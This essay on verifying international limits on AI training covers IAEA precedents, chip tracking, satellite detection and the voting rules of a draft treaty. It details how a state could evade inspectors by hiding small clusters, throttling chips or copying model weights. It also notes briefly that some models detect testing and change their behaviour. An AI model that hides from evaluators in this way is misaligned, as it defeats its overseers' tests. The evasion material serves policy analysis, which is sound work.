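Critics could show that Amano's sympathies distorted the agency's findings only with evidence that he had overruled his staff or hidden results that Washington disliked. The record on the 2011 annex mostly suggests otherwise. Experts in the safeguards department had reached equally strong conclusions in 2009, when ElBaradei was still in charge, and Amano decided to publish. His 2015 report, which allowed the Board to close the case, was more cautious, but by then Washington wanted it closed. Both reports suited American policy when they appeared, so we cannot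 tell from them whether he would have resisted it.

Even if the suspicion is unfounded, it reduces the value of the endorsement. In the invented example above, a mixed body approves 10% of false charges. If a listener decides after reading the cable that the real figure is 40%, then for that listener an approval raises the chance that the charge is true from 20% to only 33%, rather than 67%, even if the agency did exactly the same tests.

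The standard remedy is to employ people from many countries. Carnegie and Carson say that organisations consider the nationality of their staff carefully and try to show the technical judgement behind their decisions. Staff from different countries can check one another, which makes it harder to write an unfair report without someone objecting or leaking it.

This remedy is difficult to apply to secret intelligence. A state that supplies documents will want as few people as possible to see them, and may object to analysts from Russia or China. If the agency agrees, the staff who judge the documents will come mostly from countries friendly to the supplier, but if it refuses, it may not receive the documents.

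The IAEA partly got around this problem in 2008, when experts from countries that had not supplied the Iranian missile papers helped Olli Heinonen's staff interpret them. Iran then disputed only whether the papers were genuine. The outside experts could not settle this because it depended on where the papers had come from, which only the supplier knew.

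## What an international AI agency could confirm for itself

Researchers have proposed several international agreements that would limit the development of the most powerful AI systems. Under any of them, a government might discover that another state was running a secret AI project and take the evidence to an international agency. The value of the agency's report would depend on whether its staff could test the claim or only repeat it.

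Developers train an AI model by using specialised chips to process huge quantities of data and gradually adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Most proposals limit the computing used for training, because it takes expensive hardware that inspectors might be able to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

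### What a government might hand over

Six kinds of evidence seem most likely. The table's last column covers both the supplier's sources and the equipment owner's trade secrets.

| Evidence | Check the agency could run | Access it needs | What the check could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase records | Ask chipmakers and resellers what they shipped; count the buyer's chips | Company records; the buyer's data centres | The person who copied the records; other customers' orders |
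| Power and cooling data | Compare them with the utility's records, then visit | Meter readings; the building | How the supplier measured the site; a factory's output |
| Satellite images | Buy other images, then visit | The building | The quality of the supplier's cameras; the site's layout |
| Intercepted messages | Check names, dates and places; interview the people named | Staff in the accused state | The tapped line; unrelated projects |
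| A defector's account | Interview the defector and former colleagues separately | The defector; other staff | The defector's identity; research methods |
| Stolen training logs | Repeat parts of the recorded training | Code, data and saved copies of the model | The theft; the developer's most valuable secrets |

Purchase records are the evidence the agency could test with the least help from the accused state, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and that only three firms make the fast memory that goes with them. If a government produced an invoice for 1,000 chips, the agency could ask these companies and their resellers whether they had shipped the order. The claim would fail if nobody had a record of the order, or if inspectors found the chips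 in a declared data centre. To protect whoever copied the invoice, the agency could ask for every sale in the same quarter, but the companies would then have to trust it with their customer lists.

Purchase records can show that chips are missing but not where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to account for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. An agency that could read the companies' private records should do better than Epoch, but it could be looking for a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which is about one 20,000th of the world's stock.

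If the tip concerns a place, the hardest task is choosing the right building. Analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. For a smaller site, the agency could compare the supplier's power readings with the local utility's, if the utility cooperated and reported its figures honestly. High consumption would still be weak evidence because many factories use as much power.

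Pictures taken during construction are often more useful than later ones. At Yongbyon, they revealed the hidden lower storey. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100s in capsules on the seabed. They found that heat sensors would probably miss a working capsule except in shallow, calm water. But to build the site, the state would need a large shipyard and one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay the power cables, and commercial cable ships broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues thought a state was more likely to hide the chips underground or in a disguised industrial building.

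An intercepted message is much harder to test. It might name a manager, a city and a starting date. The agency could check whether the manager existed and worked in that city, but a forger could have looked up the same facts. Inspectors would learn more by interviewing the manager, but they would need the accused state's permission, and that state might work out from their questions which conversation was intercepted. The agency would often do better to use the message only to choose a building to visit.

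Agency staff could test a defector's account by asking about things the staff had already seen for themselves, such as the layout of a declared data centre, and comparing the answers with those of other former employees. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists people who might know about a hidden cluster, including builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, lawyers, purchasing clerks and researchers. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini each credit between 287 and 1,254 contributors. A much smaller project would probably need far fewer people, and Baker and colleagues warn that the number could fall further as AI systems take over engineering work.

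Stolen training logs, which record how a model changed as it trained, could be less useful than they look. Agency staff could take a copy of the model saved partway through, repeat the next stretch of training on chips they trusted, and check whether the result roughly matched the next saved copy. A crude forgery would fail this test. Staff could also check whether the log recorded a realistic number of unexpected stops. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, according to figures that Teague and colleagues quote. At the same rate, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about 14 times in 29 days, so a log of such a run with no stops would be suspicious.

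None of these checks would show who had trained the model. A forger with enough chips could do a real training run and attribute it to another country. The supposedly Iranian graph leaked in 2012 had the same weakness. If the agency confirmed only the calculations and then announced that a particular state had trained the model, it would be passing off the accuser's claim as its own finding.

### Which methods are ready

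In a working paper for the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three monitor chips. Security features inside the chips could record what they compute, network taps could read the data that passes between them, and sensors could measure how much electricity they use. The other three layers, which rely mainly on people, are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

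An agency could start using interviews and whistleblowers fairly soon, though nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined state. The technical methods are further off. Some chips already on sale have suitable security features, but individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' protections. The most thorough network taps would require new versions of the hardware around the chips. Engineers could add power sensors to existing equipment, but these would show only roughly how much computing had taken place. Baker and colleagues conclude that a state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

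In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at once, if states let them in. They thought chips that could securely report their own location were at least two years away, and that most other methods needed years of research. They argued that greater access can often make up for missing technology. For example, if no device can prove what a chip is doing, an inspector can read the code it runs. Reading the code could expose valuable secrets, so they suggested that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with restricted contact with their home countries.

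Baker and colleagues prefer tests that reveal only whether a model passes or fails. The two sides could run these tests on computers that both had helped to secure. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic, using security features in existing chips. The pilot showed that the basic idea can work when the company is willing. But a government trying to hide something would have much more reason to attack the equipment, and Baker and colleagues expect that current versions of it could be hacked.

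These devices would do little to test a tip about a hidden site, because inspectors can attach them only to chips they have already found. Before a visit, the agency would have to rely on suppliers' records, satellite images, people outside the country and the intelligence itself. It would need the accused state's consent to enter the site, interview current staff, read code or install equipment.

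A 2026 comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, by Koopmanschap and Barten, suggests that this is a serious weakness. The proposals paid more attention to controlling known chips than to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to control known sites, if necessary by cutting off the power. But they argue that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden chips will become unworkable before the other tasks do. They judged technical feasibility without a field trial, and did not assess legal objections or disputes over sovereignty, which would make the search harder.

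An AI agency could therefore depend on governments for leads even more than the IAEA does. Baker and colleagues point out that a third-party verifier would lack major states' intelligence capabilities, though those states could share their findings. If the accused state refused a visit, the agency could report the refusal, as the IAEA did with North Korea. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for an explanation and then investigate the suspicious site or staff more closely. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off its declared AI chips during the investigation. The shutdown would pressure the government, but a hidden cluster could keep running.

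### The lack of a uranium particle

Some critics doubt that an AI agency could ever have evidence as persuasive as the IAEA's laboratory results. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material, but "AI capabilities have no equivalent". A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

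The agency could check hardware rather than capabilities. Chips, power lines and cooling plants are physical objects, so inspectors can check compliance with rules about them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 H100s in an undeclared warehouse would be a violation even if nobody had switched them on. Inspectors could confirm the violation themselves by counting the chips, regardless of who supplied the tip.

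This answers Rost's objection fairly well while the chips are still in the building, but much less well once someone has moved them. Inspectors found uranium at Varamin about 16 years after Iran cleared the site, but a chip leaves no comparable trace. Scher and Thiergart think that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because they look like other computers, "lacking notable physical attributes". A heavy power supply and cooling pipes in an empty hall would suggest that it had once held computers, but inspectors could not tell from the hall whether these were AI chips or what they had computed. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with the steel cylinder at Parchin.

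Even if inspectors find the chips, they may not be able to tell what the chips have been used for. Training usually uses more of a chip's capacity than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart give illustrative figures of 40% for training and 20% for ordinary use. An inspector with a power meter might notice the difference, but a violator could run the training at 20%, which would take twice as long but look more like an ordinary service.

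A rule against having the chips is therefore easier to check than a rule against using them in a certain way. But it also restricts people who are doing nothing dangerous. A university with 17 H100s, for example, would have to move them to a monitored facility or split them up, even if it used them only to study the weather.

### A training run that takes 29 days

Suppose a state hides 1,000 H100-class chips and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁷ a second, so they reach the proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment, the site needs 1.4 megawatts. The 1.4-kilowatt assumption is reasonable because figures for larger clusters from Scher and Thiergart and from Teague and colleagues work out at 1.2 and 1.5 kilowatts a chip.

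| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | About 5 years |
| 100 | 140 kilowatts | About 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | About 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | About 3 days |

A limit of 16 chips might work because anyone who stayed within it would need years to break the limit on training (first row). Satellites are reliable for clusters above 10 MW, but only the largest of the four exceeds that, and it would finish training in three days. The 1,000-chip site would use about as much electricity as 1,300 American homes. It would also be too small for the methods Baker and colleagues describe, which they designed to oversee thousands of chips working for several months.

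The IAEA has rarely worked at anything like this speed. It asked to visit the suspect building at Parchin in February 2012 and got its samples in September 2015, by which time the hidden cluster could have completed about 45 such runs. The North Korean case moved faster, but about seven months passed between the mismatch in the samples and the formal request for a special inspection. The Board then allowed another month, long enough for the whole training run. The accused governments caused much of the delay in both cases, and a state with a hidden AI project would have the same reason to stall.

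A late finding would also be less useful than in a nuclear case. Inspectors who find undeclared uranium can weigh it, seal it and watch someone dilute it. A trained model is a computer file, and one with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A two-terabyte drive, which Baker and colleagues price at about $90, could hold 14 copies. If the state promised to delete the model, the agency could not confirm that every copy was gone.

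A late finding would still be useful. Inspectors could monitor the chips to prevent the next run. The state would also need chips to use the model at scale, so taking control of them would limit what it could do with the copies it kept. Other governments could impose penalties and prepare defences. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could prevent violations indefinitely, so they see verification partly as a way to gain time to prepare those defences.

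One run that barely exceeded the limit might also do little harm. Two existing models would already have broken it, as the draft by Scher and colleagues gives estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. But the draft sets the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and training methods keep improving. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, about 110 chips could achieve in a month what now takes 1,000 chips a month. The smaller cluster would be harder to find, and a late discovery would matter more if the model was dangerous.

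An agency might have longer than 29 days to act, however, because the state would first have to buy the chips, prepare a building and connect the power. A tip during those months could lead inspectors to the site before training began. Early tips would probably consist of purchase records or construction photographs, which the agency could test more easily than an intercepted message or a stolen log. The agency would still need a right to enter the building within days, because a government that could negotiate over access for a month could finish the training run in that time.

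## Who would control the intelligence given to an AI agency

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty. Inspectors could enter a suspected site only if the United States and China both agreed, and would then get access within 24 hours. Both governments would also receive a copy of every tip that reached the agency.

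### The bodies that already exist

No international agreement limits AI training today, and governments created the existing AI bodies for other purposes. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts assess existing research on AI's risks and benefits and summarise it in an annual report. Their work might help governments agree on how dangerous a secret training run would be, but it isn't obvious how intelligence such as an intercepted message would fit into a summary of research.

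Several governments have AI safety or security institutes, which test new models. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that by September 2024 ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of these institutes. He expected them to exchange information such as the date on which a company planned to start training. Such information comes from cooperative companies, so it would not reveal a project that a foreign state was hiding. Because each institute is part of a government, other countries would treat its accusation against a foreign state as that government's own, whatever the institute's powers at home.

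The United States and China are setting up their own channel, after a poor start. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls on chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials view any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but they arranged no inspections, and neither is likely to let the other examine the computers involved.

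In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, what would count as an incident, or what information each side would provide.

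On 11 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The next day EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to carry news of accidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that acts on its own) breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A government would mostly use such a channel to admit that something of its own had gone wrong.

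A government could also use the channel to confront the other side about a hidden project, much as the American ambassador apparently confronted General Zia in 1979. But this would inform only the accused, and no third party would test the claim. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. That is especially difficult with an accusation, because the government receiving it is the one most likely to look for the source.

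Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical six-stage path, with secure channels between Washington and Beijing in the second stage and their proposed treaty in the fourth. They acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

### A tip's route through the draft

The treaty would forbid its members from developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its members would form a coalition with two main organs. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would do roughly the work of the IAEA's Secretariat. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would oversee it.

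Article III gives these two governments a great deal of control. They would appoint the Director-General for four years, decide whether to give him a second term, and pay for the regular budget. They would also be the only members of the Council, which would need consensus for every "proactive" decision, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. Scher and colleagues modelled the Council on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the Board can decide by majority, as it did when it referred Iran over Russian and Chinese objections.

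Under Article X, the technical body's Information Consolidation division would accept intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers. The technical body would have no intelligence service of its own. Scher and colleagues argue in their notes that a self-sufficient service would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because governments already have strong reasons to watch one another.

Any member state could then request a challenge inspection, which would need the Council's approval by consensus. The host would have 24 hours to grant access, during which officials from a member state could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. No state would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

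Article XI offers a slower route. The accuser sends its concern to the accused state, the Director-General and the Council. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the Council can investigate and decide whether there was a violation. It can then order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures ranging from cyberattacks to air strikes.

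| Step | Who decides | Could an accused Council member stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the tip | The technical body | No, but it would get a copy |
| Demanding an explanation | The accuser | No, but its answer could be evasive |
| Ordering an inspection | The Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Choosing the inspectors | The accuser and the accused | It could reject names |
| Finding a violation | The Council | Yes |
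| Informing the public | The Director-General | Probably, if it used its veto in time |
| Taking Protective Actions | Any member state | No |

The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer could argue that finding a violation is reactive and needs no consensus. But the draft has no other voting rule, and two members who disagree cannot form a majority. None of these articles requires an accused member to step aside.

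The Council members' right to copies comes from another part of Article X, which requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. This contradicts the aim of the information division, which Scher and colleagues say is meant to assure intelligence services that the risk to their methods is minimal. It is also the opposite of UNMOVIC's rule that governments should supply intelligence and get nothing back.

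If Carnegie and Carson are right that states share more with agencies that protect their intelligence, the United States and China would send the technical body very little about each other. They would risk less by sharing intelligence about other countries, so the division would probably have the least information on the two countries with the most computing power.

### Washington accuses Beijing

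Suppose American analysts have an intercepted call and a thermal image that point to 1,000 undeclared chips in a Chinese warehouse. The accusation would be plausible, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But if the United States gave its file to the technical body, the Chinese government would receive the intercept too, so the United States would probably give only the warehouse's address.

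The United States could request an inspection without waiting five days for an explanation. If China agreed the same day, inspectors could be inside by the next day. That would be soon enough to interrupt the 29-day training run in the earlier example, or the 11.7-day run that Scher and colleagues calculate for the same number of chips running at full speed.

But the draft sets no deadline for the Council to decide on an inspection, and searches at the gate begin only after the Council has called for the inspection. China could spend three days asking for more information while staff emptied the building. A thousand chips fill 125 eight-chip servers, which a few lorries could carry away. American satellites might photograph the lorries but would not show what was in them.

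China could also refuse the inspection. It might be hiding the chips, or the warehouse might hold military equipment that it did not want an American-approved team to see. North Korea gave the military reason in 1993, and an innocent state could honestly give it too. The IAEA's Board could treat North Korea's refusal as non-compliance, but under the draft such a finding would require the accused Council member's own vote.

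Article XIII lets the Director-General inform the public if he believes this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The article mainly concerns tests of declared models, but the notes acknowledge a tension between this power and the secrecy of Article X, so Scher and colleagues evidently expect the power to apply more widely. China could veto the decision to publish, but this would achieve little if the Director-General had already spoken. He would also need China's agreement for a second term.

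The United States could publish the accusation itself, but other governments would then have only a rival's word for it. It could also take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if it had "credible evidence", though the draft calls for sanctions and other measures first except in emergencies. The Council would review the Protective Actions afterwards, but the American government could veto a finding against itself. The two vetoes could therefore prevent any ruling on either the hidden project or the attack on it.

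Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines, hoping that states would wait for rulings before acting, but a dispute between the two Council members might not produce a ruling. Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The best argument for the consensus rule is that both governments would need to use it repeatedly. If China refused an American request, it could expect the United States to refuse the next Chinese one. Both would also know that too many refusals could destroy an agreement they had joined because they feared superintelligence. These incentives might work for routine suspicions. They are least likely to work when one side is hiding something important, because the hidden project may be worth more to it than future inspections of its rival.

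### Both accuse a third state

The process works much faster if the accused state has no seat on the Council. The United States and China could approve an inspection within an hour, and the accused state would have to open the site within a day. That state could object to particular inspectors, but the technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should shorten any dispute. A state that had not joined the treaty would have no duty to let inspectors in.

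A joint accusation by the United States and China could persuade other governments because the two disagree about so much else. Suppose that each would endorse 80% of true accusations and 20% of false ones, and that a listener initially thinks an accusation has a 20% chance of being true. If the two countries judge independently, both will endorse 64% of true accusations and 4% of false ones, so their joint endorsement raises the listener's estimate to 80%. If they always reach the same decision because their interests are the same, it raises the estimate to only 50%.

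The United States and China might well have the same interests when a third country is accused. According to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China has about 15%. Both have a commercial and military interest in keeping a third country from catching up, so other governments could reasonably suspect them of being too ready to believe an accusation against it.

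An inspection that found undeclared chips would remove much of that suspicion. But Article XI does not require an inspection before the Council finds a violation. The two members could compare their own intelligence, declare a state guilty, and announce the finding in the coalition's name. If nobody had tested the charge, they could be laundering their intelligence through the coalition.

The accused state would have five days to explain itself but no clear right to see the evidence. Article XI requires the Council to provide "appropriate information" relevant to the concern, but does not specify who receives it or how much. The Council may invite other states of its choosing to its discussions and show them sensitive material. The accused might therefore have to dispute documents it could not study, as Iran did.

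A mistake could have severe consequences, since the Council can recommend military action. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. They caution that a precedent shows that states can do something but does not guarantee that it will work. The strikes also stopped the IAEA's inspections of Iran's enriched uranium.

### A small state accuses one of the two

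Suppose that customs officers in a small member state find papers showing that 1,000 chips, labelled as scrap, went to an American military base. The government can use Article XI to demand an explanation, and the United States must provide one within five days. A detailed answer is useful because the technical body can check it. If the United States said that the chips had gone to a recycling plant, the technical body could ask the plant.

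If the United States simply denied the accusation, the small state could do little, because the United States could refuse the inspection and block any finding. Both Council members would also have copies of the customs papers, so the United States would know what evidence the accuser had, and China could use it for its own purposes. The draft protects individual whistleblowers from retaliation but not governments that accuse a powerful state, so a country that depended on American trade or troops might decide not to make the accusation.

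The country holding the papers might do better to take them to China, which has a seat on the Council and an intelligence service that could look for more evidence. China could not force an inspection either, but it would be harder to ignore. However, the accusation would then appear to come from China and lose the advantage of coming from a country with less at stake.

An engineer at the base who reported the chips would face a similar danger. Article X lets the technical body disclose a whistleblower's identity only when "strictly necessary", but it also forbids the body to filter what it passes to Washington. The draft does not specify which rule takes precedence. Reporting anonymously would help, because the staff would have no name to pass on. But if only 12 people knew about the cluster, American investigators could still identify the engineer from the details of the report.

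An accused Council member can therefore prevent an inspection and a formal finding, whether the accusation comes from its rival or from a small state. It cannot stop a government from demanding an explanation, publishing its own evidence or, in theory, taking Protective Actions, though a small state is unlikely to take them against the United States or China.

### Removing the veto

Excluding the accused from the vote would not solve the problem. If only two governments have seats and one is accused, the other would decide alone, even if it made the accusation.

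The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues name as their model for challenge inspections, has a stronger rule. Under its Article IX, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The AI draft instead requires every Council member, including the accused, to approve an inspection.

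If the AI treaty adopted the chemical rule, an inspection in a dispute between the United States and China would go ahead automatically, because no Council member would be left to vote against it. Either state could make frivolous requests to get inspectors into the other's military bases, but the limit of 20 inspections a year would restrict how often this happened. The OPCW's experience also suggests that a strong right to request inspections can go unused.

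Scher and colleagues included the veto in the draft because, they argue, no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and powerful states will join only if it suits their security. Automatic inspections might keep both countries out. The draft allows other states to join the Council, but under a consensus rule each new member would bring another veto. Adding members would make findings more credible to outsiders, but also harder to reach unless the voting rule changed.

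Limiting what the technical body hands over would be easier. The body could give both governments the results of inspections while keeping the original tips secret, as originator control normally requires. The governments would lose some information about third states, but each could tell the body more about the other without exposing its sources. The notes to the draft already describe originator control as commonplace in intelligence sharing.

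### Other designs

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would resemble the IAEA more closely. It would set safety standards for the largest AI systems, monitor the companies and data centres that develop them, and help other countries share the benefits. It could begin with cooperation between national institutes and add inspections later. The IAEA also started small, with early safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. States could also verify an agreement themselves, without an agency.

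| Design | Who would hold the intelligence | Authority it could lend | Independence it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition in the draft by Scher and colleagues | The technical body, Washington and Beijing | Strong if the two rivals agree; little against either of them | The two control its budget, leadership and findings |
| Belfield's International AI Agency | Its own staff, if it followed IAEA practice | Potentially broad, if its members disagree about other things | It would need governments for leads about hidden sites |
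| National verification | Each government separately | None beyond the accuser's own | None, because there is no agency to influence |

Belfield does not include receiving governments' intelligence among his agency's three tasks, but the agency would need tips less than the coalition would. He focuses on training runs of about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the other draft. Under the same assumptions as in the 29-day example, a state would need about 29,000 chips and 40 MW of power to finish such a run in 100 days, and satellites could reliably find a site that large.

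A higher limit therefore makes the agency less dependent on whichever government has the best spies. It also allows much more training, including some that Scher and colleagues consider too dangerous. Belfield admits that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better methods greatly reduced the computing needed to build a dangerous model. A state could then build one at a smaller site, and his agency would need tips after all.

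The agency's authority would depend on who joined. Belfield thinks it could grow out of cooperation among allies in the network of institutes, and his list of the network's members does not include China. If an agency with those members accused China, it would have the same weakness as the 11-government team that monitors North Korea. If China joined, the agency's findings would carry more weight, but governments would be slower to trust it with secrets about China.

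Belfield answers three common criticisms of the comparison with the IAEA. One is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. He replies that the main states already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce better evidence. The Swiss talks a few months before he wrote suggest that he was too optimistic about China. His case was stronger by May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, alarmed both governments, according to the Los Angeles Times.

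He responds to the criticism that AI is intangible by noting that the equipment used to train it is physical. This is true but does not help with copies of a finished model. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, citing its role in setting standards and detecting non-compliance. The agency's record on Iran supports him on detection but is less encouraging about what happens after a finding.

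Belfield contrasts his agency with an International AI Organisation, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, which would certify countries instead of companies and data centres. It would check whether a government regulated its developers properly, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization checks aviation authorities. It would handle fewer secrets, so it would reveal less. But a government running a secret project could still pass if it had excellent rules for everyone else.

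Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, also wants a multilateral body similar but not identical to the IAEA. He worries about countries that have few advanced chips and depend on models others have released for public download. If powerful states restrict access and offer nothing in return, he argues, users will move to places that nobody supervises. A coalition led by Washington and Beijing would therefore have reason to worry about its legitimacy. Countries that saw it as a way to protect two leading producers would have less reason to report smuggling or send it tips.

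### Verification without an agency

The United States and the Soviet Union usually checked their arms agreements themselves. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, each side relied on its own satellites and inspectors. According to Scher and colleagues, monitors could watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years and weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not go inside the factories. Two rivals could similarly watch a data centre from outside by measuring its electricity use and heat.

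This approach protects intelligence well because neither side has to give its file to anyone. It also avoids damaging an agency's independence. But a government that finds a violation has only its own word to support the accusation.

The dispute over the INF Treaty shows how slow persuasion can be. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and inspectors could not check because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The NATO allies did not jointly endorse the accusation until December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the following year. If America's closest partners took more than four years to do so, less friendly countries would probably take longer to accept an accusation about a warehouse of chips.

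Scher and colleagues keep national verification in their design because they think the United States and China will both insist on using their own analysis. This is a fair defence of the draft if its main purpose is to reassure the two governments about each other. An independent agency would then matter less, since each government would trust its own satellites more than any Director-General. But the draft also asks other states to join in sanctions and to accept military action without retaliating. Those states would have good reason to want a judgement from someone other than the two governments making the accusation.

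Courts can sometimes provide one. According to Gomes, by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The draft treaty implies a price of about $31,000 a chip, so that would be roughly 5,000 chips. In a criminal trial, defendants can see and challenge the evidence, and a judge who does not work for the intelligence services decides what to admit. But a conviction would establish only what the smugglers did. A foreign government that had received the chips would not be on trial, and no American court could order it to open the building where they were.
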